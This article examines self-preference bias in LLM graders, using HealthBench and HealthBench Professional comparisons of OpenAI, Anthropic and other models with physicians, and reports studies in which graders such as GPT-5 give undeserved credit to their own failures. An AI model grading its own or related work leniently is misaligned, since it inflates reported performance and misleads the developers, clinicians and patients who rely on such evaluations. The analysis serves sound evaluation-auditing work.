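# Self-preference bias when a developer's own language model grades its models against physicians

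## Rubric grading and the grader's possible bias

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to grade its own answers more generously than answers of the same quality from others. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use them to grade answers as well as write them, because human grading is slow and expensive.

In medicine, a developer's model can be both the grader and one of the models being graded. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a medical benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 and another of its models, o3, outscored physicians. If a grader favours its own developer's models, part of such a win comes from the grading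 rather than the answers.

### From a conversation to a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations like those a patient or clinician might have with a chatbot. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the task for a model or physician is to give "the best possible response to the user's last message", in OpenAI's words as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

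Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for it. Each criterion is a yes-or-no statement about the response, worth positive points if it describes good behaviour and negative points if it describes a fault. HLTH (2025) notes that the number of points reflects how important physicians thought the criterion was. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that runs on the UK government's testing software, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. A response earns 7 points for safety monitoring instructions and 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and it loses 8 if it fabricates clinical information.

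The grader is the language model that decides whether the response meets each criterion. It receives the conversation, the response and a single criterion, and returns a short explanation with a verdict of true or false. Each criterion requires a separate call to the grader, so one conversation can take 10 to 20 calls. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) reproduce the grader's instructions in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* and report that it never sees the points.

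Those instructions leave some room for judgement. A response has to satisfy every part of a criterion, but it may skip items that the criterion lists only as examples. If the criterion mentions stomach trouble from iron supplements "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", a response that mentions only cramps still passes. For negative criteria, the grader must report whether the fault is present, regardless of the response's overall quality. The lenient verdict on a criterion worth −8 is therefore "false", since "true" takes 8 points off the response's score.

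A short formula turns the verdicts into a score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a study that uses HealthBench to test its own models, writes it out in this form:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, which can be any value from −10 to +10 except zero, and $z_j$ is 1 if the grader judges that the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric. Negative points count in the numerator but not the denominator, so a perfect response scores 1 and a bad one can score below zero. The benchmark result is the average score over all conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1, with each conversation weighted equally regardless of the length of its rubric. Physicians'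 responses are scored the same way to give the baseline that a model has to beat.

An invented case shows how much a single verdict can matter. A man writes that his father has had pressure in his chest for half an hour, and asks whether they can wait until morning. The response reads, in effect, "Your father is having a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." The rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Correct verdict | Grader's verdict |
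|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services at once | +10 | met | met |
| Says what to do while waiting for the ambulance | +7 | not met | not met |
| Uses plain language | +5 | met | met |
| States a definite diagnosis that the facts cannot support | −8 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | (10 + 5 − 8) / 22 = **0.32** | (10 + 5) / 22 = **0.68** |

The grader mistook the first sentence for a sensible warning and missed the unsupported diagnosis, which more than doubled the score. Averaging over a benchmark dilutes such errors. If the grader made a mistake of this size in one conversation out of twenty, always in a model's favour, the model would gain about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

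That sum depends on the grader being lenient only with the model. Suppose instead that it wrongly grants each side a quarter of the points that side failed to earn. A model that deserves 60 out of 100 then gets 70, and physicians who deserve 40 get 55, so the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 15. Equal leniency can narrow a lead, but it cannot create or reverse one. To inflate a model's lead, the grader has to wrongly grant the model's missed points at a higher rate than the physicians', or wrongly deny more of the points the physicians earned.

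### Why rubrics were expected to help

Rubric grading is the newest of three common ways to use a model as a grader. Another is pairwise comparison, where the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The third is a single overall mark, where the grader rates one answer on a scale such as 1 to 5.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes weaknesses in both older formats, pairwise comparison and single marks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so twelve models need 66 pairings for every question. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When deliberately similar answers were swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model from Anthropic did so 24% of the time. Single marks avoid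 the ordering problem, but they can miss small differences and are likely to drift when the grader changes.

In the same study, Zheng and colleagues were the first to measure the suspected favouritism, by comparing the win rates that model graders gave six models with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude with a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers called this "self-enhancement bias", a term from the psychology of social cognition, but they did not claim to have established the effect, because the data were limited and the graders also favoured some other models. A controlled test was also hard to design, because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

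A year later Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found a way around part of that difficulty. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge one another's summaries. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 judges quality the same way, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with a confidence of 0.3. For each pair of graders, the two confidences added up to more than 1, so at least one grader was biased towards its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues also linked the strength of this preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text, a possible mechanism that matters for any attempt to hide authorship from a grader.

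Rubrics looked like an improvement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, presents yes-or-no checks as a replacement for vague judgements of degree, with HealthBench as its large-scale example. There are also decent reasons to expect less favouritism from a grader using a rubric. It grades one response at a time, and the models in the 2024 experiments were worse at recognising their own summaries when shown them singly. It answers yes or no, so it cannot inflate a score on a numerical scale. Physicians have already set the criteria and their weights, so a grader that favours long, tidy answers cannot reward length or tidiness unless a criterion mentions it.

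Pombal and colleagues considered that reasoning plausible and tested it. On instruction-following tasks, they found that rubrics led to much less self-preference than pairwise comparison, but about as much as single scores.

A yes-or-no question can still be a matter of opinion, which makes that result less surprising. Readers will rarely disagree about whether a response mentions an ambulance, but they may disagree about whether it "gives overly complex technical explanation", another of the sample criteria from Inspect Evals. The yes-or-no format can also magnify a small bias. A grader slightly biased toward an answer might raise its overall mark from 3 to 3.2, but on a borderline criterion worth 10 points, the same bias changes the score by either 10 points or nothing.

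### Three biases that can widen the same gap

Panickssery and colleagues defined self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts from other models and from humans. That is reasonable for a first study, but a comparison with physicians has to separate three tendencies that the definition combines, because each could put a model ahead of the physicians.

Self-preference in the narrow sense is a grader's bias toward only its own outputs. If GPT-4.1 had this bias as the grader, its own score would rise relative to the physician baseline, but o3's would not change.

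Family preference is a grader's tendency to favour other models from its own developer or model line. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, this bias would inflate the scores of o3 and other related models relative to the physicians' scores, but would not inflate the scores of competitors' models.

Machine-text preference is a tendency to rate text from any language model above human text of equal quality. It would widen the gap between physicians and every model in the table, including competitors' models, and it could occur no matter whose model did the grading.

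The biases can also add up. When GPT-4.1 grades itself against physicians, both self-preference and machine-text preference may affect the scores. When it grades o3, family preference replaces self-preference, and when it grades one of Anthropic's models, only machine-text preference should remain. A study that compares models only with one another will tend to miss machine-text preference, because that bias raises all their scores. Finding no self-preference supports the ranking of models, but it doesn't show whether the comparison with physicians is fair.

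Recent work has begun to separate self-preference from family preference. Pombal and colleagues measure a grader's treatment of its own outputs and its treatment of related models' outputs separately, comparing each only with its treatment of unrelated models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses graders that never score their own outputs, so any favouritism towards a grader's own family can't be self-preference. Still, a competitor counted as unrelated may be partly related to the grader. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, since developers train on similar data and sometimes train one model on the outputs of another.

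The 2024 summarisation study shows how easily the third bias can be mistaken for the first. All three graders showed their strongest self-preference when comparing their own summaries with human-written ones. Each model may have favoured its own text or machine-written text in general, or the human summaries may have been worse. Adding up two graders' preferences cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the people who wrote the human summaries did not grade anything.

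A reader's comment under the EA Forum version of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* offers an explanation of self-preference that doesn't involve vanity. To grade an answer, a model in effect has to answer the question again and compare. Two runs of the same model agree more often than two different models do, so the grader is more likely to mark its own answer correct. The commenter adds that the same would happen with one person at two sittings. On this account, a model that gives an outdated drug dose in its response will tend to pass the same dose when it grades. Models with similar training could share the error, which would produce family preference. Physicians would be least likely to share it because they learned medicine elsewhere.

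When the grader shares a model's error, the effect on the grade depends on how the physicians wrote the criterion. If the criterion states the correct dose, the grader only has to check whether the response contains it. If it requires that the response "gives accurate information about dosing", the grader can rely only on the same knowledge that produced the error.

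## Find out who wrote, selected, answered and graded

A grader's self-preference bias matters most when its developer also controls the rest of the comparison. An audit therefore starts by recording who wrote the tasks, who chose which to keep, who wrote the criteria, who answered, which model graded and who published the result. The table lists these for OpenAI's two comparisons with physicians. The last column shows which way each role could have biased the result, which is a reason to look closer, not proof that it did.

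| Role | HealthBench (May 2025) | HealthBench Professional (April 2026) | Possible tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task author | People, plus synthetic generation | Physicians, in conversations with OpenAI's own product | Towards models, because chat is their usual format |
| Task selector | OpenAI | OpenAI, which over-represented the hardest conversations about 3.5 times | Against the models that struggled with those conversations, probably OpenAI's |
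| Criterion author | Physicians working with OpenAI | Physicians working with OpenAI | Against the grader's own tastes, but towards models that learned from the same physicians |
| Respondent | Models, physicians alone, and physicians editing model answers | Models, and physicians with unlimited time and web access | Time and web access help physicians; the chat format hurts them |
| Grader | GPT-4.1 | Reportedly GPT-5.4 | Towards OpenAI's models |
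| Publisher | OpenAI | OpenAI | Towards OpenAI's models |

### HealthBench: physicians alone and as editors

People wrote some of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and the rest were synthetic, according to DHInsights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

Some physicians answered on their own. Others received answers from OpenAI's models and could edit or add to them. OpenAI tried this with its models of September 2024 and again with those of April 2025. Inspect Evals lists the scores:

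| Respondent | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0.13 |
| Physicians with GPT-4o and o1-preview (September 2024) | 0.31 |
| Physicians with GPT-4.1 and o3 (April 2025) | 0.48 |
| The April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

In 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, but by April 2025 they no longer could. DHInsights summarised the earlier result as physician-written responses beating AI-written ones, which is easy to misread because the physicians who did better had started from a model's answer. Physicians working alone had the lowest scores even in 2024, as The Decoder reports.

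Only an enormous bias could produce the gap between 0.13 and 0.49 by itself. If the 2025 models had also deserved 0.13, GPT-4.1 would have had to wrongly grant them about 41% of the points they missed, while granting the physicians none of theirs. Competitors' models also did well on the benchmark, with xAI's Grok 3 scoring 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scoring 0.52, against 0.60 for OpenAI's o3. A preference for OpenAI's models can't explain the Grok and Gemini scores, although a preference for machine-written text could have contributed to them.

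The physicians also scored low because about 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness. A physician who writes three correct sentences will miss many points no matter who grades. OpenAI cautioned that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. The physicians scored 0.13, below the 0.16 that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, although the two figures may not cover the same conversations. A score that low probably reflects unfamiliarity with the format as well as the quality of the medical advice.

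The editing results are harder to interpret. If a physician in 2025 replaced a paragraph by GPT-4.1 with a better one, a grader that favours its own writing might not credit the improvement. The scores of 0.48 and 0.49 could mean that physicians had nothing left to add, or that they added something and GPT-4.1 missed it. In the 2024 test, GPT-4.1 graded edits to text from related models, not to its own text. The models had improved in the meantime, since o3 scored 0.60, nearly double the 0.32 of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the grader's relationship to the text also changed, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the shift was due to better answers.

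When HealthBench was released, Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI and human health at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, warned that grading by a model "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", according to HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*. He wanted wider human review before anyone used the benchmark to support safety claims. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with physicians' about as often as physicians agree with one another.

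### HealthBench Professional: a stronger baseline and a smaller gap

The second comparison came with the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks covering clinical consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Each task is a conversation that a physician held with ChatGPT for Clinicians, and physicians also wrote the rubrics, according to TechTarget.

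OpenAI made the physician baseline stronger this time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* reports that physicians answered tasks in their own specialty "with unbounded time and web access". They scored 43.7 out of 100, compared with the equivalent of 13 for unaided physicians on HealthBench. The best model result was 59, compared with 60 on HealthBench. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to say which change helped the physicians, but a physician baseline evidently depends heavily on how the developer sets it up.

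The grader was reportedly GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons before answering. Anyone who relies on the comparison should confirm both details in OpenAI's own documentation, because the possible biases depend on them. The InclusionMed Collaboration independently reran the benchmark for *InclusionMed* (2026) and collected eight responses to each task, or 4,200 graded responses per model. Averaging that many grades reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias in the grader.

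The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that GPT-5.4 was the grader.

| Respondent | Score | Lead over physicians | Biases that could have raised the score relative to physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 | Self-preference, machine-text preference |
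| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 | Self-preference, machine-text preference |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 | +3.3 | Machine-text preference |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 | Family preference, machine-text preference |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 | Family preference, machine-text preference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 | +0.1 | Machine-text preference |
| Physicians | 43.7 | | |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 36.1 | −7.6 | Machine-text preference |

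OpenAI confirms GPT-5.4's score of 48.1 in its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety and performance report released with that model. The score would be 51.9 without a deduction for long answers.

The 15.3-point lead belongs to ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that gives the model a search tool for medical literature. The table contains no comparable clinical product from a competitor. GPT-5.4 scored 10.9 points higher inside the product than outside it. Self-preference is unlikely to explain most of that difference, because GPT-5.4 wrote both sets of answers. The Decoder considers it unclear how much came from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. The tasks were conversations with that same product. But the physicians had web access, so a model with search is arguably the fairer comparison.

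Without the product, GPT-5.4 leads physicians by 4.4 points. That lead could come from a much smaller bias than the HealthBench gap would require. Ignoring the length deduction, the grader would have to wrongly give GPT-5.4 about 8% of the points it missed and wrongly give the physicians none. To produce the product's 15.3-point lead, the grader would have to wrongly give it about 27% of the points it missed.

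Claude's result is some evidence that OpenAI's lead didn't come only from self-preference. With a competitor's model as grader, Claude still beat the physicians by 3.3 points and finished ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. A preference for machine-written text could have helped Claude, but any such preference wasn't strong enough to put Grok above the physicians. The order of the top two bare models is much less certain, because GPT-5.4 leads Claude by only 1.1 points and even mild self-preference could explain that gap.

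### Hard tasks and who finds them hard

OpenAI's choice of tasks probably put its own models at a disadvantage. About a third of the tasks came from red teaming, in which physicians deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder doesn't specify which models struggled with these conversations, but they were probably OpenAI's, since the physicians were talking to ChatGPT for Clinicians.

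Suppose, for example, that hard conversations make up 10% of the original pool and 35% of the benchmark. A model that scores 70 on ordinary conversations and 30 on hard ones would average 66 on the pool but 56 on the benchmark. If physicians score 45 on both kinds, the model's lead shrinks from 21 points to 11.

That only happens if the conversations are harder for the model than for the physicians. If physicians also lose 40 points on the hard ones, the lead doesn't change. Cases with missing information or conflicting guidelines are difficult for everyone, but other tasks will be hard because of a quirk of one model that a physician wouldn't notice. If competitors' models don't share that quirk, the selection would also have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models relative to Claude and Gemini.

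The handicap is also likely to shrink over time. A conversation that was too hard for an older model may be easy for its successor, so the selection may have put OpenAI's newest model at less of a disadvantage than the models the physicians were testing.

OpenAI also describes "multi-stage physician adjudication, and careful data filtering". Filtering can remove badly written tasks, but it can also change which side wins. If the filter removed conversations on which physicians disagreed, for instance, the remaining tasks would have more settled answers, and a model that has learned the standard guidelines should do well on them. An auditor should ask how many tasks the developer dropped, why, and whether anyone had already seen the models' scores.

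### What physician-written criteria can and cannot prevent

Both comparisons benefit from having criteria written by physicians, which limit what a grader can reward. HealthBench Professional also requires few verdicts from the grader. It has 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations, according to *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026). That is just over two per conversation, compared with nearly ten in HealthBench. But each verdict carries more weight as a result. In a conversation with two equally weighted criteria, one mistake changes the score by 50 points.

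The physicians weren't entirely independent of the models, though. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. OpenAI uses their feedback both to improve ChatGPT's answers to health questions and to create rubrics for measuring those answers. This is different from training a model on the benchmark itself, but OpenAI's models may have learned what this group of physicians likes to see, while the physicians who wrote the baseline answers may never have had such feedback. Even a perfectly neutral grader wouldn't remove that advantage. It would also be a real improvement for users if the group's preferences are good.

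The wording of a criterion can change scores too. Dixit and Hosseini looked at criteria that bundle several requirements. If a criterion asks for "at least one of the following", a response gets all the points for a single item. If it asks for "all of the following", a response that misses one item gets nothing. They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same graders mark the same responses again.

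As they expected, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores and splitting the "all" criteria raised them. Splitting every bundle lowered the scores of six models on HealthBench Professional by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, but did not change their ranking under either grader.

That is reassuring for comparisons between models, but the experiment included no physician answers. Physicians could be affected differently if they write less. A brief answer that names one acceptable treatment does as well on an "at least one" criterion as a long answer that names four. Splitting the criterion would take most of the points away from the brief answer but none from the long one. If the physicians' answers were shorter, the original wording helped them, and OpenAI's lead would be larger with such criteria split. Whether it *should* be larger is a medical question,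 and Dixit and Hosseini accept that "at least one" may be exactly what the physician who wrote the criterion meant.

They also had language models search the criteria for defects. A majority of five models classed 55.9% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, meaning they test the wrong thing or demand something the user didn't ask for. This number deserves less weight than the regrading results because the five models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, and no physicians checked the labels.

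### OpenAI's defence of the comparison

OpenAI has several answers to the objection that its models came first on a benchmark it built. One is that outsiders have reached similar results. It cites two medical evaluations, MedMarks and Stanford's MedHELM, that both rank its models above other language models. These evaluations support OpenAI's ranking of models more than its claim about physicians.

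The developer has also made the benchmark and its data openly available. This is probably its best argument, because anyone who suspects the grader can choose a different one and run the tasks again. Outsiders did so with 22 models in *InclusionMed*, for example. But repeating the comparison with physicians requires the physicians' answers, or new answers from other physicians, as well as the tasks and rubrics.

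Before the launch, OpenAI's physician advisers tried ChatGPT for Clinicians on 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. That result didn't need a language model as grader, but the advisers weren't comparing the responses with physicians' answers, so it can't show that the product is better than a physician. Being safe and accurate is also a lower standard than the benchmark's, because a response can meet it and still leave out half the items in a rubric. This is how the same product can get 99.6% in one test and 59.0 in the other.

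OpenAI also compared ChatGPT for Clinicians directly with physicians on citations. Three independent physicians each specified the correct sources for 355 examples, and OpenAI reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human physicians did. Checking a citation against a list depends much less on the grader's taste than deciding whether an explanation is clear. But the result covers only one part of a clinician's task, and OpenAI had built special search and citation tools for that part.

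### Comparisons with a different grader

OpenAI has also used physicians as judges. It asked physicians to answer representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free ChatGPT users had at the time, above both the physicians and OpenAI's older models. It also found fewer failures in the model's answers, such as missed warning signs or advice that didn't fit local healthcare.

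No OpenAI model acted as grader here, so a model's bias towards its own developer's answers can't explain the result. OpenAI still set up the study, recruited the physicians and published the result, and physicians who recognise a chatbot's style may favour or penalise it. Even so, the result makes it harder to argue that physicians score below the models only when a related model grades them.

A claim that a model "outperforms physicians" also means little unless it specifies the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, below the 43.7 that OpenAI had reported for physicians in April. So a model that beat physicians on representative health conversations, with physicians judging, would have lost to them on difficult clinical tasks with a model as grader. The two results are compatible because the tasks, the physicians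 and the method of judging all differed.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares four of its own models on HealthBench Professional, without physicians and with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. Before the deduction for length, Opus 5 scored 73.4, Claude Mythos 5 scored 70.3, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 62.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.3. Opus 4.8 ranked itself last, but that doesn't rule out self-preference, because it may have deserved an even lower score.

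After the deduction, Opus 5 scored 59.8, which is 16 points above OpenAI's 43.7 for physicians. The gap doesn't establish that Opus 5 beats physicians, because Anthropic's Opus 4.8 graded the 59.8 and an OpenAI model reportedly graded the 43.7. If Opus 4.8 gives higher scores for the same answers, part of the gap comes from the change of grader. To make the comparison, Anthropic would have to grade the physicians' answers with Opus 4.8 as well.

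## Measure how far a grader favours its own models

A researcher measuring a grader's bias needs answers from several authors and a set of verdicts to check the grader against. Pombal and colleagues assembled both for the first study of self-preference in rubric grading, published in April 2026. They used twelve models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two of Meta's Llama 4, three of Alibaba's Qwen 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered the same tasks, then graded all twelve sets of answers, including its own.

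The researchers did this on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The researchers turned 5,685 tests of the code into criteria, and the grader had to judge whether the code would pass each test. On these two benchmarks, a program supplies the reference verdict, the one that counts as correct.

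No program can check whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion, so the reference verdict was a majority vote of five graders, one from each model line: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-120B and the largest of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Physicians wrote the criteria, but they gave none of these verdicts and wrote none of the answers. The HealthBench results therefore show how far a grader departs from a group of other graders on answers written by models. If the five voters share a mistake, a grader that judges the criterion correctly counts as wrong.

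### Counting undeserved credit

The basic measure is the overestimation rate. It covers only the criteria on which a response deserved no credit, and gives the share of them on which the grader ruled in the response's favour. For grader $J$ and author $A$:

$$O(J,A) = \frac{\text{criteria where } A \text{ deserved no credit but } J \text{ ruled in its favour}}{\text{criteria where } A \text{ deserved no credit}}$$

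On a positive criterion, the grader gives undeserved credit when it rules "met" but the reference verdict is "not met". On a negative criterion, the grader gives undeserved credit when it rules "not met" even though the response committed the fault, so the response escapes the deduction. A response that avoids the fault isn't counted, because the grader can't give it undeserved credit.

The invented chest-pain case shows both kinds. The response deserved no credit on two of the four criteria because it left out what to do while waiting for the ambulance and stated a diagnosis the facts couldn't support. The grader caught the omission but wrongly gave credit on the diagnosis, so it overestimated one of the two criteria, a rate of 50%.

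A high rate on a grader's own answers doesn't prove self-preference, because the grader may be lenient with everyone. The self-preference ratio corrects for this by dividing the rate on its own answers by its average rate on unrelated models' answers:

$$R_{\text{self}}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{A \in S_J} O(J,A)}$$

$S_J$ is the set of authors outside the grader's own model line. Excluding other models in that line keeps any preference for them from raising the denominator and hiding self-preference. A ratio of 1 means the grader treats its own failures the same as failures by authors in $S_J$.

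GPT-5's own answers deserved no credit on 12,054 HealthBench criteria, according to the reference vote. As grader, GPT-5 gave credit on 998 of them, or 8.3%. Its average rate for answers from the ten unrelated models was 5.4%.

$$R_{\text{self}} = \frac{998 / 12{,}054}{0.0539} = \frac{0.0828}{0.0539} = 1.54$$

GPT-5 was thus 54% more likely to give undeserved credit for its own failures than for an unrelated model's. The absolute effect is modest. At the 5.4% rate for unrelated models, GPT-5 would have given itself about 650 undeserved credits, so the excess is about 350 over 5,000 conversations, or one per 14 conversations.

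### The spread between graders

GPT-5 had the highest ratio of the twelve graders on HealthBench. Six graders had ratios clearly above 1, four had ratios clearly below it, and GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too close to 1 to classify. The table shows six of the twelve graders. Its last column gives the points, on a 100-point scale, that each grader added to its own score relative to how it treated all authors.

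| Grader | Undeserved credit, own answers | Undeserved credit, unrelated models | Self-preference ratio (95% interval) | Centred score for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) | +10.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) | +0.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) | +1.5 |
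| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) | −0.2 |

Self-preference varies between graders, so no single correction works for all of them. Maverick was harder on its own failures than on other models' failures. A single grader's ratio can also vary greatly between tasks. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code failed (38%), but under 2% of those that unrelated models' code failed, which gives a ratio of 20. Part of that may reflect how hard GPT-5's rare mistakes are to spot, although Pombal and colleagues still found a high ratio after allowing for difficulty. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but this is based on 7 mistakes in 32 chances and the interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so an auditor should ask for the counts when a ratio is reported without them.

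The ratio and the points also rank the graders differently. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, has a lower ratio than GPT-5 but gives itself more than twice as many extra points. It wrongly passes about half of all models' failures, so even a modest relative difference affects thousands of verdicts.

### From verdicts to points

Someone reading a benchmark table needs the bias in points. Pombal and colleagues took the score that a grader gave an author, subtracted the score that the reference vote gave, and then subtracted the grader's average difference across all twelve authors. With $s_J(A)$ for the grader's score and $s^*(A)$ for the vote's, the centred score difference is:

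$$d(J,A) = \big[s_J(A) - s^*(A)\big] - \frac{1}{12}\sum_{A'}\big[s_J(A') - s^*(A')\big]$$

The second term removes general leniency or strictness. GPT-5's value for itself is +4.6 (interval 4.1 to 5.2), which means that GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points better, relative to the vote, than it scored the average author. The value is not the difference between GPT-5's score for itself and the vote's score for GPT-5.

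GPT-5 probably gained the 4.6 points mostly by being less strict with itself than with other models. Undeserved credit can hardly explain the whole gain, even allowing for the different weights of the criteria. GPT-5 gave itself 998 undeserved credits, but it gave unrelated models about 1,075 each, because they failed more criteria and so offered more chances. It was also a strict grader overall. It disagreed with the vote on about 14% of all verdicts, and the counts imply that it was harsher than the vote in more than four-fifths of those disagreements.

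The self-preference ratio doesn't fully measure how far a grader favours its own models, because it counts only undeserved credit and ignores credit that the grader wrongly withholds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a ratio slightly below 1 but still gives its own answers a 1.5-point advantage. In a comparison with physicians, withheld credit could matter just as much as undeserved credit. A grader that never excuses a model's omission can still inflate the model's lead if it fails to recognise a correct point in a physician's terse sentence.

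### GPT-5 and its relative

GPT-5's only relative in the study was GPT-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Pombal and colleagues report a family ratio of 1.37 for GPT-5. They define this ratio without the grader's own answers, but the published figure appears to include them. In a separate comparison of the two models, GPT-5's overestimation rate for itself was 1.26 times its rate for GPT-oss-120B. This implies a rate of about 6.6% for GPT-oss-120B and a ratio of about 1.22 for that model alone. Averaging 1.22 with GPT-5's ratio for itself, 1.54, gives 1.38, which is very close to the published 1.37. The same check on LiveCodeBench matches to two decimal places.

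Even 1.22 looks like family preference, but GPT-5's centred score for GPT-oss-120B is −1.5, so GPT-5 did not favour it in points. The two figures can both be right because GPT-oss-120B is fairly strong and had fewer failures to excuse. Even at a higher rate, it received only about 1,020 undeserved credits, slightly fewer than the average unrelated model. GPT-5 could also withhold credit from it as readily as from any other model.

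That result is mildly reassuring for scores like o3's on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, but it comes from a single pair of models, and Pombal and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1. Google's models behaved differently. Gemma 3 4B gave the two larger models in its family 8.5 and 5.8 extra points.

### The most exposed criteria

Some criteria leave more room for self-preference than others. Pombal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 211,872 HealthBench verdicts from 400 conversations, all on criteria where the answer deserved no credit. They estimated how much each feature of a criterion changed the odds of undeserved credit when the grader was marking its own answer, beyond any effect the feature had on all answers. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature added no self-preference.

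| Feature of the criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication theme | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referral theme | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health theme | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses theme | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative points | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The most striking estimate, 6.5 for the communication theme, is also the least useful, because its interval runs from a slight effect to an implausibly large one. Pombal and colleagues warn that their method makes such intervals a little too narrow. HealthBench separately labels criteria by the quality they test, and those labelled "communication quality" showed no extra self-preference. The data support some effect for the communication theme, but the interval is too wide to take 6.5 literally.

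The estimate for emergency referral is somewhat firmer, and bias there has more serious consequences. If a grader does not penalise its own failure to send someone to hospital, the score hides the kind of error that is most dangerous to patients. The estimate for negative criteria is precise but small, since an 8% rise in the odds would increase an overestimation rate of 8.3% to about 8.9%.

Completeness criteria had an odds ratio of 0.99 with a narrow interval. Instruction-following criteria showed no clear effect. An auditor with few physician hours could start with emergency criteria and faults that carry large deductions, more because of the harm a wrong verdict could do than because of these odds ratios.

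### The same answers under different graders

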